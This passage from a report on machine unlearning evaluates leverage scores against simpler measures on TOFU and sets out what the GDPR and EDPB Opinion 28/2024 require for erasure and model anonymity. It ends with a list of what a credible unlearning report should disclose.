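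They calculated the scores on a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model trained on TOFU. They then used gradient difference and NPO to remove 1 or 5 per cent of TOFU's authors, and SimNPO to remove 5 per cent, with three seeds each. For every tested example, they measured the gap between the unlearned and retrained models' losses.

On 400 retain-set questions, the rank correlation between score and gap was between 0.26 and 0.49. The average gap for the highest-scoring quarter of questions was 1.3 to 3.7 times that of the lowest-scoring quarter. On the forget set, the correlations were weaker, between 0.14 and 0.29, with practically none for NPO with the 1 per cent forget set.

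The leverage scores did not predict the size of the gap, so they can't replace measuring it. Overall, they did no better than simpler measures, such as the original model's loss or gradient size on an example. Their correlations ranged from 0.17 lower to 0.06 higher than those of the simpler measures. A developer could use any of these scores to choose which retained examples to inspect first, and it is sensible to start with the simpler ones.

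### What data-protection law asks

The right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR applies only in certain circumstances, such as when people withdraw the consent that the processing relied on. It has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression. The article does not mention AI models or define a technical test for erasure.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous (Opinion 28/2024). Under the opinion, such a model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the data of people in the training set from it, or obtain that data through queries, using all the means reasonably likely to be used. The opinion lists membership inference and the reproduction of training data among the attacks developers should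 test.

The opinion mentions unlearning as a possible response when people report that a model has memorised or repeated their data, but does not specify how to verify that the unlearning worked. If a developer processed the training data unlawfully, regulators may order the developer to erase part of the dataset. Where that is not possible, they may order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model, if this is proportionate.

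The opinion's test for anonymity is closer to requiring that nobody can recover the data. Neither the opinion nor Article 17 requires similarity to a retrained model. A model that matches a retrained one could still fail the opinion's test, because the retain set might contain the same person's details in another document. A model could also pass while being far from the retrained one, if the two differed only in how they refused questions.

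A good unlearning score therefore does not prove legal compliance. Cosma and Finke state that their measures are not compliance tests under Article 17, and Zhao and colleagues warn against using approximate diagnostics as compliance certificates.

### What a credible report should disclose

A final score can miss most of what happened during unlearning. Zhao and colleagues followed one run of gradient difference on TOFU's 5 per cent forget set and measured the gap between the unlearned and retrained models' losses on each example. Averaged over the forget set, the gap started at 2.38, fell to 1.09 at step 31, then rose to 1.45 by step 60. For the quarter of examples on which the retrained model had the lowest loss, the gap fell from 1.22 to 0.90, then rose to 1.25, slightly above where it started.

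The final average shows that the model moved closer to the retrained one overall, but not that it was closer halfway through or that some examples ended up further away. The choice of settings matters too. For example, Naderloui and colleagues tuned their unlearning methods to match a retrained model's accuracy, which a developer without a retrained model could not do.

A developer who claims that a model behaves as if it never saw the data should therefore disclose:

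- the seed baseline, including how many models the developer retrained and at what scale;
- the distance from the retrained models before and after unlearning, on both the forget set and the retain set, along with the measure used;
- the stopping rule, whether the developer fixed it in advance, and whether it relied on a retrained model;
- how the developer chose the hyperparameters, including every setting tried and the score used to select among them.
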